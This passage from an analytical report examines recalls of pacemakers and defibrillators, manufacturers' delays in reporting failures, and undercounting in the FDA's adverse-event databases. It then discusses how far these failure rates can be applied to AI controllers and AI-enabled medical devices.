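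Other studies have found far fewer problems. *Clinical Inferences of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Device Analysis at Autopsy* (Sinha, Crain and colleagues, 2016) reports on 84 devices removed during autopsies at Johns Hopkins and sent to their manufacturers, who found one pacemaker battery that had run down early and one defibrillator that had reset because of cold, possibly in the morgue. But nearly half of these patients had not died suddenly, and a manufacturer's analysis would not normally question a doctor's choice of settings. *Exploring postmortem practices for cardiac device interrogation in the UK* (Morgan, Betemariam and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 3,194 people who had died with a device, of whom 12% had a potentially fatal malfunction.

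European pathologists' guidelines have recommended since 2017 that doctors remove and read the device after a suspected sudden cardiac death, according to *Determination of time of death by blinded post-mortem interrogation*. Few hospitals seem to check devices routinely. Morgan and colleagues surveyed British hospital trusts, and of the 75 with a mortuary that replied, only 15 routinely checked devices after death. Three of those 15 said they put the findings in the medical record, and two passed them on to the medical team. Each mortuary handled an average of about 2,400 deaths a year, and about 5% of the dead had a device, so the 60 trusts without routine checks handle roughly 7,000 devices a year. Some of these trusts do read a device if a coroner or doctor asks.

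### How many failures make a pattern?

When a device fails, doctors can't tell at first whether the cause is a bad component or a fault in every device of that model. If somebody returns the device, the manufacturer's laboratory can often find out. After its 2005 recalls, Guidant commissioned a panel of outside experts to review its procedures. In their *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (2006), Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues noted that no manufacturer had a system to ensure the return of removed devices.

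The panel also said that Guidant's engineers usually opened a trend analysis after four similar events within 12 months, although one event was enough if they had safety concerns. For the 137 serious recalls from 2013 to 2022, Healio (2024) gives a range of six to 54 complaints before the recall began. A single clinic will rarely see that many. At the known failure rate of the Prizm 2 DR, a clinic would need about 7,200 patients with the device to have a 95% chance of seeing even four failures.

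Doctors at the Minneapolis Heart Institute noticed a pattern of failures in Medtronic's InSync III, a pacemaker that coordinates the two ventricles. A battery fault could make it stop pacing without warning. The institute had implanted 448 of them and saw the first one fail in May 2015. After the fourth failure, in late September, the doctors contacted Medtronic, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic recalls InSync III pacemakers due to power-failure problem* (2015). Medtronic recalled the device about two months later.

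Medtronic already had reports from elsewhere. The first battery failure appeared in the FDA's MAUDE database in April 2014, and 22 more followed before the recall. *Outcomes Before and After the Recall of a Heart Failure Pacemaker* (Sengupta et al., 2020) concluded that Medtronic and the FDA had known about the problem for 19 months by then. If the reports had arrived at an even pace, the fourth would have come within about three months. They more likely came faster toward the end, but Medtronic probably had several well before the Minneapolis doctors called.

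Before the recall, battery failures had led to one death, one cardiac arrest, five fainting episodes and six cases of worsening heart failure. Three more patients had fainted because of a loose wire connection. Medtronic's recall letter did not mention the wire defect, although reports of it went back to January 2009, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Outcomes Before and After Recall of a Heart Failure Pacemaker* (2019). Medtronic also did not warn doctors that reading the pacemaker could stop it from pacing.

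Some people defended the timing of the recall. Charles Love, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins, told Carroll that a first failure looks significant only in retrospect, and that a manufacturer needs time to work out whether returned devices have anything in common. The American College of Cardiology's reviewer pointed out that 23 failures among 96,800 devices is only 0.02%, and that a premature recall could have sent thousands of patients into risky surgery.

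Love is right about the first few reports, but his argument is weaker by the twentieth. The 0.02% is also misleading, because only 22,000 of the pacemakers were still in use. More than half of the devices that doctors replaced as a precaution showed signs of potential failure. The risk of surgery was a good reason not to recommend replacing every device, but Medtronic could have warned doctors without recommending replacement. Doctors would at least have known to consider the pacemaker as a possible cause when a patient fainted, and to be careful when reading the device.

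### Guidant's three years of silence

Guidant found the flaw in the Prizm 2 DR in February 2002, after reports of failures, according to court documents cited by MassDevice. It changed how it made the device that April and again in November. But it did not tell doctors, and they went on to implant about 4,000 devices without the full correction. Guidant shipped 1,300 of these from its stock.

In March 2005, Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died when his Guidant defibrillator, a Prizm 2 DR, short-circuited. His cardiologist, Barry Maron, discovered that Guidant had already reported similar failures to the FDA's database. He urged the company to make the problem public, but it refused, according to *Physicians caught in a spot with heart-device recalls* (O'Reilly, 2005). Guidant did not write to doctors until late May, when The New York Times was about to run a story on the defect. The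 company knew of more than 25 short circuits by then, according to *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005). It announced a recall on 17 June.

The panel attributed Guidant's silence partly to the company's policy of informing doctors if a device performed worse than expected or if Guidant had a strategy to recommend. The Prizm 2 DR failed so rarely that it met neither condition. Guidant had also concluded that replacing the devices was riskier than leaving them in. That may well have been true for patients who already had one, but it didn't justify implanting another 4,000, because hospitals could have used a corrected device in the same operation.

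The panel recommended sending even one event to senior reviewers if it involved a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to recur in other patients. The reviewers would then advise on notifying doctors. Under that rule, the overall failure rate would no longer have been a reason not to notify them.

Prosecutors charged that Guidant had also falsely told the FDA in August 2003 that its design changes did not affect safety or effectiveness, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. Guidant pleaded guilty in 2010 to misleading the FDA. A judge later ordered it to pay more than $296 million and placed it on probation for three years, the Justice Department announced.

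The publicity exposed other faults. FDA officials reviewing the Prizm 2 DR asked whether related models had the same weakness, and learned the extent of the short circuits in two Contak Renewal models. On the same day in June, Guidant also recalled 21,000 other defibrillators because of a programming error that doctors could fix at a regular visit.

Robert Hauser of the Minneapolis Heart Institute first drew attention to the Prizm 2 DR failures, according to NEJM's *What Are the Lessons of the Riata ICD Lead Recall?* (2012). He was also the senior author of the InSync III study. The institute's research foundation runs a registry that records device failures from several centres (DiMarco, *Electrophysiologic Implanted Device Failure*, 2007), so its doctors were unusually well placed to spot patterns. One institute was central to both cases, which suggests that similar patterns elsewhere may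 have gone unnoticed.

### Time to detection and time to public notice

The table separates the two delays in each case. It shows the InSync III battery fault twice, first from Medtronic's position and then from the Minneapolis doctors'.

| Case | First known failure | Detection | Notice to doctors or the public | Failure to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidant Prizm 2 DR | By February 2002 | February 2002 | Late May 2005 | Unknown | 39 months |
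| InSync III, Medtronic | By April 2014 | April 2014, if the first report counts | November 2015 | Unknown | 19 months |
| InSync III, Minneapolis | May 2015 | Late September 2015 | November 2015 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Philips monitoring software | July 2022 | Probably July 2024 | December 2024 (doctors), January 2025 (public) | Up to 24 months | 5 to 6 months |

For the two implants, most of the known delay came after the manufacturer had reports of failures, while at Philips most of it came before anyone noticed the problem. When a pacemaker fails, the patient faints and there is a device to examine, but when software does not pass on a recording, there may be no complaint and no broken part. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped patients while Philips was unaware of the problem. Philips might have helped them by regularly sending known dangerous rhythms through the whole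 system to check that they reached a technician.

After a failure is found, the timing of a recall depends mainly on the manufacturer. The FDA can order a recall but rarely does. The US Congress's audit office counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and manufacturers started all of them voluntarily (GAO, 2025).

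## What do recall and adverse-event databases miss?

Suppose a firmware fault makes an ICD fail to detect a dangerous rhythm. The patient faints, the rhythm stops by itself, and she recovers. For this to be recorded as a software failure, her doctor has to suspect the device, somebody has to report the event, the manufacturer has to find the cause, and the report has to reach the FDA with the right labels. A failure can go unrecorded at any of these steps, and researchers have measured how many are lost at several of them.

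### Failures that look like something else

When a pacemaker's software fails and the patient faints, the doctor may blame heart disease. Nobody can count unrecognised failures directly, but *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) found a large gap between the recall and adverse-event databases and the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department tracks malicious software in its 156 medical centres, and between 2009 and 2011 it detected 142 infections affecting 207 medical devices. One infection forced a heart catheter laboratory to send patients to another hospital.

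The team found none of these infections in the FDA's MAUDE database. MAUDE had nearly 1,000 codes for types of problem, but only three concerned security or patient data. Only nine reports had one of those codes, and only one was relevant. It described a monitoring system that had sent an ICD patient's data to a clinic that no longer treated the patient. The four reports under "computer system security" concerned a wheelchair and three joint implants.

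Hospitals did not necessarily break the rules in all 142 cases, because they do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and some reports may have been filed under other codes. The infections were ordinary computer viruses on hospital equipment, not attacks on implants. But Kramer and colleagues suggested that clinical staff are unlikely to be able to tell an infected computer from one that has crashed or become slow, and this reason for missing reports applies to software faults in general.

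### Devices that never reach a laboratory

If the doctor does suspect the ICD, she may have it removed. *An analysis of implantable cardiac device reliability* used manufacturers' annual reports to the FDA for 2003 to 2007. US doctors implanted 459,300 ICDs and 256,392 CRT-Ds (defibrillators that also pace both ventricles) in those years. On average, only 22.6% of removed ICDs and 20.3% of removed CRT-Ds went back to the manufacturer for analysis.

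If the unreturned devices were defective as often as the returned ones, the true number of malfunctions would be 4.4 times the confirmed number for ICDs and 4.9 times for CRT-Ds. These estimates are probably too high, because doctors are more likely to return a device they suspect is defective. But there were many unexplained removals. Each year, doctors removed about 50 ICDs for every 1,000 implanted so far, not counting those whose batteries had run down normally.

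Even when an adverse event is reported, manufacturers often haven't evaluated the device. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, they had done so for only 37% of the 5.1 million events reported to MAUDE from 2015 to 2019.

### Events that nobody reports

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% had seen an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Dividing the two suggests that 38% of those who had seen an event had reported at least one. The surveys varied a lot, and using the ends of the confidence intervals gives a range of 21% to 69%.

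The share of events that get reported is probably even lower, because a nurse who has seen ten events and reported one counts as someone who reports.

Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). It still matters when hospital staff don't report failures, because manufacturers can't report failures they haven't heard about. Kramer and colleagues thought that time pressure, unclear guidance, and a lack of incentives and legal protection all discouraged hospital staff from reporting.

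### Reports outside the public database

For almost 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions without the reports appearing in MAUDE. Companies with an exemption sent the agency a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing a public report for each event. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* brought this to wide attention in 2019. Companies had reported at least 1.1 million events this way since 2016.

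Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the programme, said that about 15 staff members were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical, and that a spreadsheet made it easier to spot a new problem or a sudden increase. But doctors who searched MAUDE did not know that reports were missing. When a surgical stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database.

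In 2019, ICDs and pacemaker electrodes still had exemptions under the programme, so public counts of their failures during the programme may be too low. The FDA released 5.7 million of the hidden reports that June. They included 176 deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Companies were allowed to report deaths this way only for certain cardiac arrests linked to heart valves. Such cases made up two-thirds of the 176.

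Another exemption let companies file one "injury" report with a spreadsheet of allegations from lawsuits attached. One such report, about pelvic mesh, covered as many as 1,175 injured patients.

Summary reports are now public, and TechNation reported that the FDA had added a field to its form for the number of events each report covers. That helps only if companies fill in the form correctly. In November 2026, Kenner described at least 12,000 events that were missing because companies had not filled it in correctly.

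### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines how often companies met the 30-day reporting deadline between September 2019 and December 2022. The table gives the results from the BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

| When the report reached the FDA | Reports | Share |
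|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown: date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the reports with valid dates, 600,497 (16%) are known to have missed the deadline, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The press release begins with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, but that includes the reports without a valid date.

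Riskier devices had more late reports: 22.4% for Class III devices, compared with 6.9% for Class I. (The FDA numbers device classes in the opposite order from recall classes, so Class III is the high-risk group and includes pacemakers and ICDs.)

According to Schneider, three of 3,028 companies sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. For one glucose monitor, the FDA received a steady flow of punctual reports, but all the late ones arrived in the month the company recalled the device, too late to alert anyone watching the database for signs of trouble. There were about 42,000 of them, or 7% of all late reports in the study.

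Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late. Some companies may have withheld information on purpose, and others may have needed time to verify what had happened, but the regulations don't allow late reports for either reason.

The FDA could also be slow to publish reports. One member of Kramer's team tested the system in July 2011 by reporting a software vulnerability in an external defibrillator. The report took nine months to appear in MAUDE.

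### Deaths in other categories

Whoever files a report must classify the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA requires them to classify it as a death if the patient died and the device may have contributed, or if the cause of death is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, checked whether deaths described in MAUDE reports were filed as deaths. They searched reports from 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 that seemed to describe a death or serious injury. Of these, 151,145 were filed as deaths. The team read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. That implies about 31,552 misfiled deaths, or 17% of all the deaths they identified.

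The device may not have caused every misfiled death, but the number of misfiled deaths may also be higher, because the method could not find deaths that the text didn't mention. CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database* gives similar results for two heart devices: 17.5% for the Sapien 3 valve and 24.7% for the MitraClip. These mistakes matter because deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

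### Missing causes

A report filed on time and in the right category may still not show what went wrong. In openFDA's counts of problem codes between late April and late August 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times. Two other codes, for insufficient information and for problems with no suitable code, appeared a total of 33,276 times. Some of those events may have involved software, but the codes can't show how many.

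Recall records have similar gaps. When Alemzadeh and colleagues searched the stated reasons for recalls using 461 computer-related words, they missed 94 software recalls, 12% of all those in their study, because the reasons contained none of those words. They found these recalls only by searching the product names and the descriptions of the repairs.

### Repairs that took years to reach the record

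Abiomed, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, makes a small heart pump called the Impella and a console that controls it. In April 2026, the company recalled some of these consoles. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Abiomed Automated Impella Controller (AIC)* (2026) attributes the recall to a retrospective review that found four hardware problems, including one in which static electricity could interrupt control of the pump's motor. MedTech Dive reported that, as of 14 April, Abiomed knew of no serious injuries or deaths.

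Abiomed had already been fixing these problems during routine servicing. The recall covered 91 consoles, apparently only those not yet serviced, so the count seems to leave out any faulty consoles Abiomed had already repaired. The FDA's record has no date for the first repairs, and it lists the cause as still under investigation.

A software repair can take years to appear as a recall. Recall Atlas' *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA data, lists a Class II recall of 30 September 2026 for firmware and software faults that Abiomed had fixed about seven years earlier, in 2019. One of the faults affected the accuracy of the console's pressure signal. According to *FDA recall Z-1175-2024* (2024), an Abiomed software update of March 2021, for consoles that did not recognise a pump, entered the record almost three years later, in February 2024.

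Abiomed may have decided at the time that these repairs did not reduce a health risk and so did not have to be reported. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA sent Abiomed a warning letter in September 2023 for failing to report quality problems with the Impella. The letter may have prompted the later reviews. A study that counted software recalls by year would list faults from 2019 or earlier under 2026.

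### How the losses multiply

None of these losses seems enormous by itself, but they compound, because a failure that gets past one can still be lost at the next. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical software failures in ICDs under favourable and unfavourable assumptions.

| Step | Favourable: share that passes | Failures left | Unfavourable: share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
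| Somebody recognises the failure | 90% | 900 | 50% | 500 |
| The device goes back to the manufacturer | 80% | 720 | 22.6% | 113 |
| Somebody reports the event | 69% | 497 | 21% | 24 |
| The report arrives on time | 84% | 417 | 71% | 17 |
| A search for software problems finds it | 88% | 367 | 50% | 8 |

The reporting shares come from the surveys of health professionals. The punctuality figures come from Everhart's study, calculated first without the undated reports and then with all of them counted as late. The 22.6% is the return rate for ICDs, and the 88% is the share of software recalls that Alemzadeh's first search found. The other four figures are guesses.

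Suppose a researcher finds 10 software failures in 100,000 device-years. The true number is about 27 under the favourable assumptions and about 1,190, or 44 times as many, under the unfavourable ones. No single step in the unfavourable column loses more than about four in five failures, but together the steps lose over 99%.

Knowing exactly what share of events people report would narrow the range from 44-fold to 13-fold, but getting every report on time would narrow it only to 37-fold.

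The unfavourable estimate is probably too pessimistic. Multiplying the shares is correct only if each was measured only among the failures that passed the previous step, and the studies did not measure them that way. A doctor who suspects a device enough to report it is also more likely to send it back. Severity also affects whether a failure is recorded, and a sudden death in front of witnesses is much more likely to be recorded than a fainting spell at home.

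### Why counts can also be too high

Publicity can increase the number of reports without any change in the devices. After a recall or a news story, doctors look harder for the problem and patients remember old symptoms. Lawsuits have a similar effect. In 2017, eight makers of pelvic mesh sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports under a reporting exemption for lawsuits.

A change in reporting rules can also change the number of reports. KFF Health News found that Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its reporting exemption had ended. A decline in the staples' quality is very unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase.

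Duplicate reports of the same event also inflate the total. If half of the researcher's 10 reports were duplicates, the favourable estimate would fall from 27 failures to 14, and the plausible range would be 14 to 1,190. A single multiplier can't correct for this, because publicity affects some models far more than others.

Even a perfect count of failures would not give a failure rate, because MAUDE does not record how many devices are in use or for how long. People file reports when something goes wrong, so devices that work without incident do not appear. Manufacturers know how many devices they have sold, but matching sales to reports is difficult. According to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, some reports lack the device's identification code, and the agency has not validated the codes it does have.

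### What MAUDE is good for

Adverse-event reports can warn of a problem even when nobody knows how many devices are in use. If three doctors in different cities describe the same strange failure, that is a reason to investigate, whether there are 5,000 devices or 500,000. MAUDE held reports of the InSync III's battery failures 19 months before Medtronic recalled that pacemaker. After his patient died, Barry Maron found earlier Guidant failures in the FDA's records.

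The written descriptions can also reveal patterns that the codes miss. *High shocking and pacing impedances due to defibrillation lead calcification* examined whether calcium was building up on a type of defibrillator lead. The researchers searched reports from 2008 to May 2019 for "calcium", "calcification" and "calcified", ran the same searches for competing leads, and read the manufacturers' analyses of returned leads. A search like this can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often.

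The batches of late reports do so much damage because good warnings depend on reports arriving on time. Everhart and colleagues suggested that the FDA use its existing powers, which range from seizing products to criminal prosecution, or that somebody regularly publish a list of the companies with the most late reports. Even a short list could make a difference, since three companies account for more than half of the late reports.

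### The case for active surveillance

MAUDE is a passive system, which means the FDA waits for somebody to send a report. In active surveillance, researchers check the routine records of everyone who has a device, including people whose device seems to work. An editorial published with Everhart's study argued that active surveillance is essential and that MAUDE should supplement it. Schneider reported that Everhart's team proposed adding each device's identification code to insurance claims and electronic health records.

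This would deal with the two largest problems in the example, because the records would show how many patients have each model and for how long, and nobody would have to decide to report anything. It could also detect failures that no doctor had recognised. If 3% of patients with one pacemaker fainted each year, compared with 2% of similar patients with another, the records would show the difference even if every doctor had blamed the fainting on the patient's heart.

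Active surveillance is much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose 2% of patients faint each year anyway, and a faulty model raises this to 2.1%. Researchers would need about 315,000 patients with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). There were only 26,000 of Guidant's Prizm 2 DR, the model with the roughly one-in-930 defect. One well-described report of a short circuit would reveal more about such a fault than years of insurance claims. Claims are also unlikely to show why a device failed, so someone would still have to examine it.

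### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA now publishes early alerts about potentially serious problems before it classifies the recall. In September 2026, it issued one about hardware, firmware and software faults in Abiomed's consoles, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026). The matching Class I entry in Recall Atlas is dated about six weeks later. Hospitals therefore heard sooner, but still only after Abiomed had reviewed its old servicing records.

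The larger change is a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched in March 2026 to replace seven older ones, including MAUDE. In June, Ran Chen (2026) wrote in an industry guide, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, that the device reports had moved to AEMS and that the public could see new ones within about a day. The FDA updated MAUDE's public version monthly.

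Faster publication removes only the delay after the FDA receives a report. Manufacturers had held more than 400,000 of the reports that Everhart's team studied for over six months before the FDA received them. Faster publication also has a drawback, because people can now read reports that nobody has checked. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, warned against turning adverse event reporting into crowdsourcing.

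According to Chen, the new system did not change who has to report device failures or how quickly, and it has no data on how many devices are in use.

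## Can these failure rates be applied to AI controllers?

Like pacemakers, AI controllers act without a person approving each action and run as many copies of the same software. But they are built differently, because their behaviour comes from training on data. Some figures for pacemakers and defibrillators are still useful as a first guess for AI controllers, but the rate of confirmed software malfunctions is among the least suitable, even though it looks like the obvious choice.

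### What the two have in common

*Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) describes pacemakers and ICDs as the established medical example of closed-loop control, in which a system acts and then senses the effect of its action. An AI controller works in the same kind of loop, so a mistake takes effect before anyone can review it and also changes what the controller senses next.

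Trials of ICD settings show that failure rates depend heavily on the limits people place on such a loop. According to AbuBaha and colleagues, slower settings in the MADIT-RIT trial of 1,500 patients cut the share who had a first unneeded treatment from 20% to about 4%. In ADVANCE III, a trial of 1,902 patients, some ICDs waited for 30 fast intervals out of 40 before treating, and others for 18 out of 24. The devices that waited longer gave 5.1 unneeded shocks per 100 person-years instead of 11.6, with no increase in fainting or deaths. These improvements came from changing settings, not from repairing software faults. An AI controller's failure rate is likely to depend just as much on when its operators allow it to act.

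Both kinds of system also receive updates while in use. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device so that each change does not need a new authorisation.

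Finally, both need a backup. AbuBaha and colleagues recommend that a trained model only propose treatments, while a simpler supervisor with fixed rules blocks any that fall outside approved limits. The supervisor would be ordinary software, so the experience with pacemakers applies to it almost directly, including the lesson from Accolade that a backup can endanger patients. Blocking a treatment is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing is not safe for a patient who needs the next pulse.

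### Where the comparison is weaker

A laboratory can check a returned pacemaker against its specification, but a trained model has no complete specification. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. An error shows up only across a group of patients. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high.

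This objection is stronger for models that advise than for models that act. If an AI controller makes a pump deliver ten times the intended dose, everyone can agree that it failed, even if nobody can find a fault. "Confirmed malfunction" is a poor match for such a failure, because it requires the manufacturer to find a defect. An unneeded shock is a closer match, because it counts as a wrong action whatever the cause. Even the lower rate in ADVANCE III is about 1,500 times the earlier rough estimate of 3.5 confirmed software malfunctions per 100,000 device-years. Using the malfunction rate for an AI controller may therefore underestimate its failure rate by a factor of more than a thousand.

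The inputs differ too. A pacemaker reads electrical signals from a few leads, while a trained model may take in camera images, text or readings from dozens of sensors. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer model that has learned to rely on strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It would wrongly flag more harmless moles on pale patients than on darker-skinned patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. Pacemakers can also react to irrelevant signals, such as those from a tensed chest muscle, but engineers can list most of the signals a lead is likely to pick up, which nobody can do for a camera.

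Failures of a trained model are also harder to trace to their cause. Medtronic traced the delayed shocks of its Aurora defibrillator to one interrupted measurement and changed the software that handled it. A trained model's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values, and there may be no single one to correct. Developers can retrain the model, but this may change its behaviour in cases it used to handle well. Ordinary updates also cause new faults, as the first Accolade update did, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. The model is also often only one part of the product. HeartFlow's software for assessing blood flow in the heart uses machine learning to extract the shape of the arteries from a scan, then calculates pressure and flow with equations from physics.

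A model's performance can also drift without any change to the model. Babic and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example because a hospital starts to treat older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from a widely used model for predicting sepsis more than doubled within weeks, because the model had trouble telling bacterial sepsis from COVID-19. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators still mostly authorise "locked" algorithms, which stay as they were at authorisation. Locking an algorithm does not prevent drift, because the patients keep changing.

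Pacemakers also have a form of drift, because their batteries age. Each battery fails at a time that depends on when its device was implanted and how much power it has used, whereas a change in the outside world can affect every copy of an AI model in the same week.

### Do one or two conditions still trigger most failures?

In the recalls that Wallace and Kuhn could judge, 97% of the failures needed only one or two conditions to trigger them. A condition was usually something a tester could set, such as a ventilator's altitude setting. It is much less clear what would count as a condition for a trained model.

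Suppose the model takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel is an input with 256 possible values, so any two pixels have 65,536 combinations, and testing every pair would take at least that many images. A computer could easily run that many tests, but nearly all the images would look like random noise. Nobody could say what the right output was, and the results would reveal little about how the model handles real images.

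Testers could instead use conditions that people recognise, such as darkness or rain, and test every pair of those. This is more promising, but one test per pair is not enough. The ventilator's fault was tied to definite values of altitude and flow, but a model might handle 99 dark, rainy scenes correctly and fail on the next. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1% of scenes of a given kind takes about 300 different scenes without a failure (explained below). Wallace and Kuhn's example of a device with 20 inputs needed 180 tests to cover every pair once. Repeating that set 300 times with fresh scenes would take 54,000 tests, which is feasible in a simulator but expensive in the real world.

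The 97% figure is at best a hypothesis about trained models. Testing it would require collecting AI failures and counting the conditions that caused each one. The figure is more likely to hold for the ordinary code around the model, which converts units, handles lost connections and passes commands to the equipment.

### How many AI medical devices control treatment?

Medical devices that use machine learning seem a good place to look for direct evidence, because the FDA already collects reports about them. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list by the end of June 2026. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Some products appear more than once, so the list contains about 1,195 distinct devices. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

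Very few of them act on patients, however. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the list in January 2026 by their main function:

| Main function | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting or producing images and signals | 780 | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction, including alerts | 380 | 28.0% |
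| Planning, guiding or delivering treatment | 104 | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | 78 | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | 15 | 1.1% |

The 104 treatment entries are a rough upper limit on the number of devices that control treatment. They include software that plans radiotherapy, helps choose the size of an implant or shows surgeons where their instruments are, and a clinician usually carries out or approves the treatment. The limit is rough because each entry has a single category, so a device that mainly interprets signals but also adjusts treatment would not be among the 104.

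Other surveys had similar results. Freyer and colleagues found 36 AI devices for intensive care in the United States and the European Union. They classified 32 as assessment tools, and judging by their descriptions, none of the 36 delivers treatment by itself. According to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, most surgical robots that the FDA has cleared are at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon directs every movement. The closest match to an AI controller may be the "artificial pancreas", in which an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* gives it as an example of AI in a life-critical device, though the algorithm doesn't have to be a trained model.

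Nearly all the direct evidence is about AI that produces images or advice. The same number of errors would probably do more harm in an AI controller.

### What the adverse event reports show

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Neither report of a death suggested that the device was responsible.

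The reports are concentrated in a few products. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor account for 594 of them, or 63%. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four product categories with the most reports account for 776, or 82%, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for only 36 of 691 AI devices (5.2%). The other 655 may be safe, little used or badly monitored, and we can't tell which without figures for their use. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Some of the reports about the glucose monitor involved mistakes by users, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had just two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the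 right people.

MAUDE reports about AI devices are also less complete than others. The event date is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general. None gives the location, which may be the most useful detail for a model whose performance varies between hospitals.

Of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about 25 devices that definitely used machine learning, only 25 (9%) mainly involved a wrong result from an algorithm. Another 218 (82%) concerned getting data into the device, and most of those were mechanical or electrical problems with one model of mammography machine. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that at least 115 of 1,401 reports (8%) from 2021 to October 2025 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These low shares don't show that the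 algorithms are reliable, because a slightly wrong measurement looks just like a right one and is harder to notice than an X-ray arm moving by itself.

Only 18 of the 266 reports were about how people used the devices, but 10 of those 18 (56%) described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) about the devices themselves. In five cases, a home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and the manufacturer called these cases user error. The difference in harm may be exaggerated, because people have little reason to report misuse that hurt nobody. But an AI controller could fail in much the same way if someone installed it for a job it wasn't trained to do.

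### One product before and after AI

The Reuters investigation also covers a rare case of a manufacturer adding AI to a product already in use. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in about three years without AI. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events in roughly four years. At least 10 people were injured, according to the reports, and two patients who had strokes are suing.

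That is about nine times as many reports a year, but it is weak evidence that AI made the system more dangerous. No figures for TruDi's use are available, and if surgeons also used it nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The reports are unconfirmed, and the lawsuits may have encouraged people to file more of them. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Counting the operations before and after 2021 would do more to settle the question than collecting more reports.

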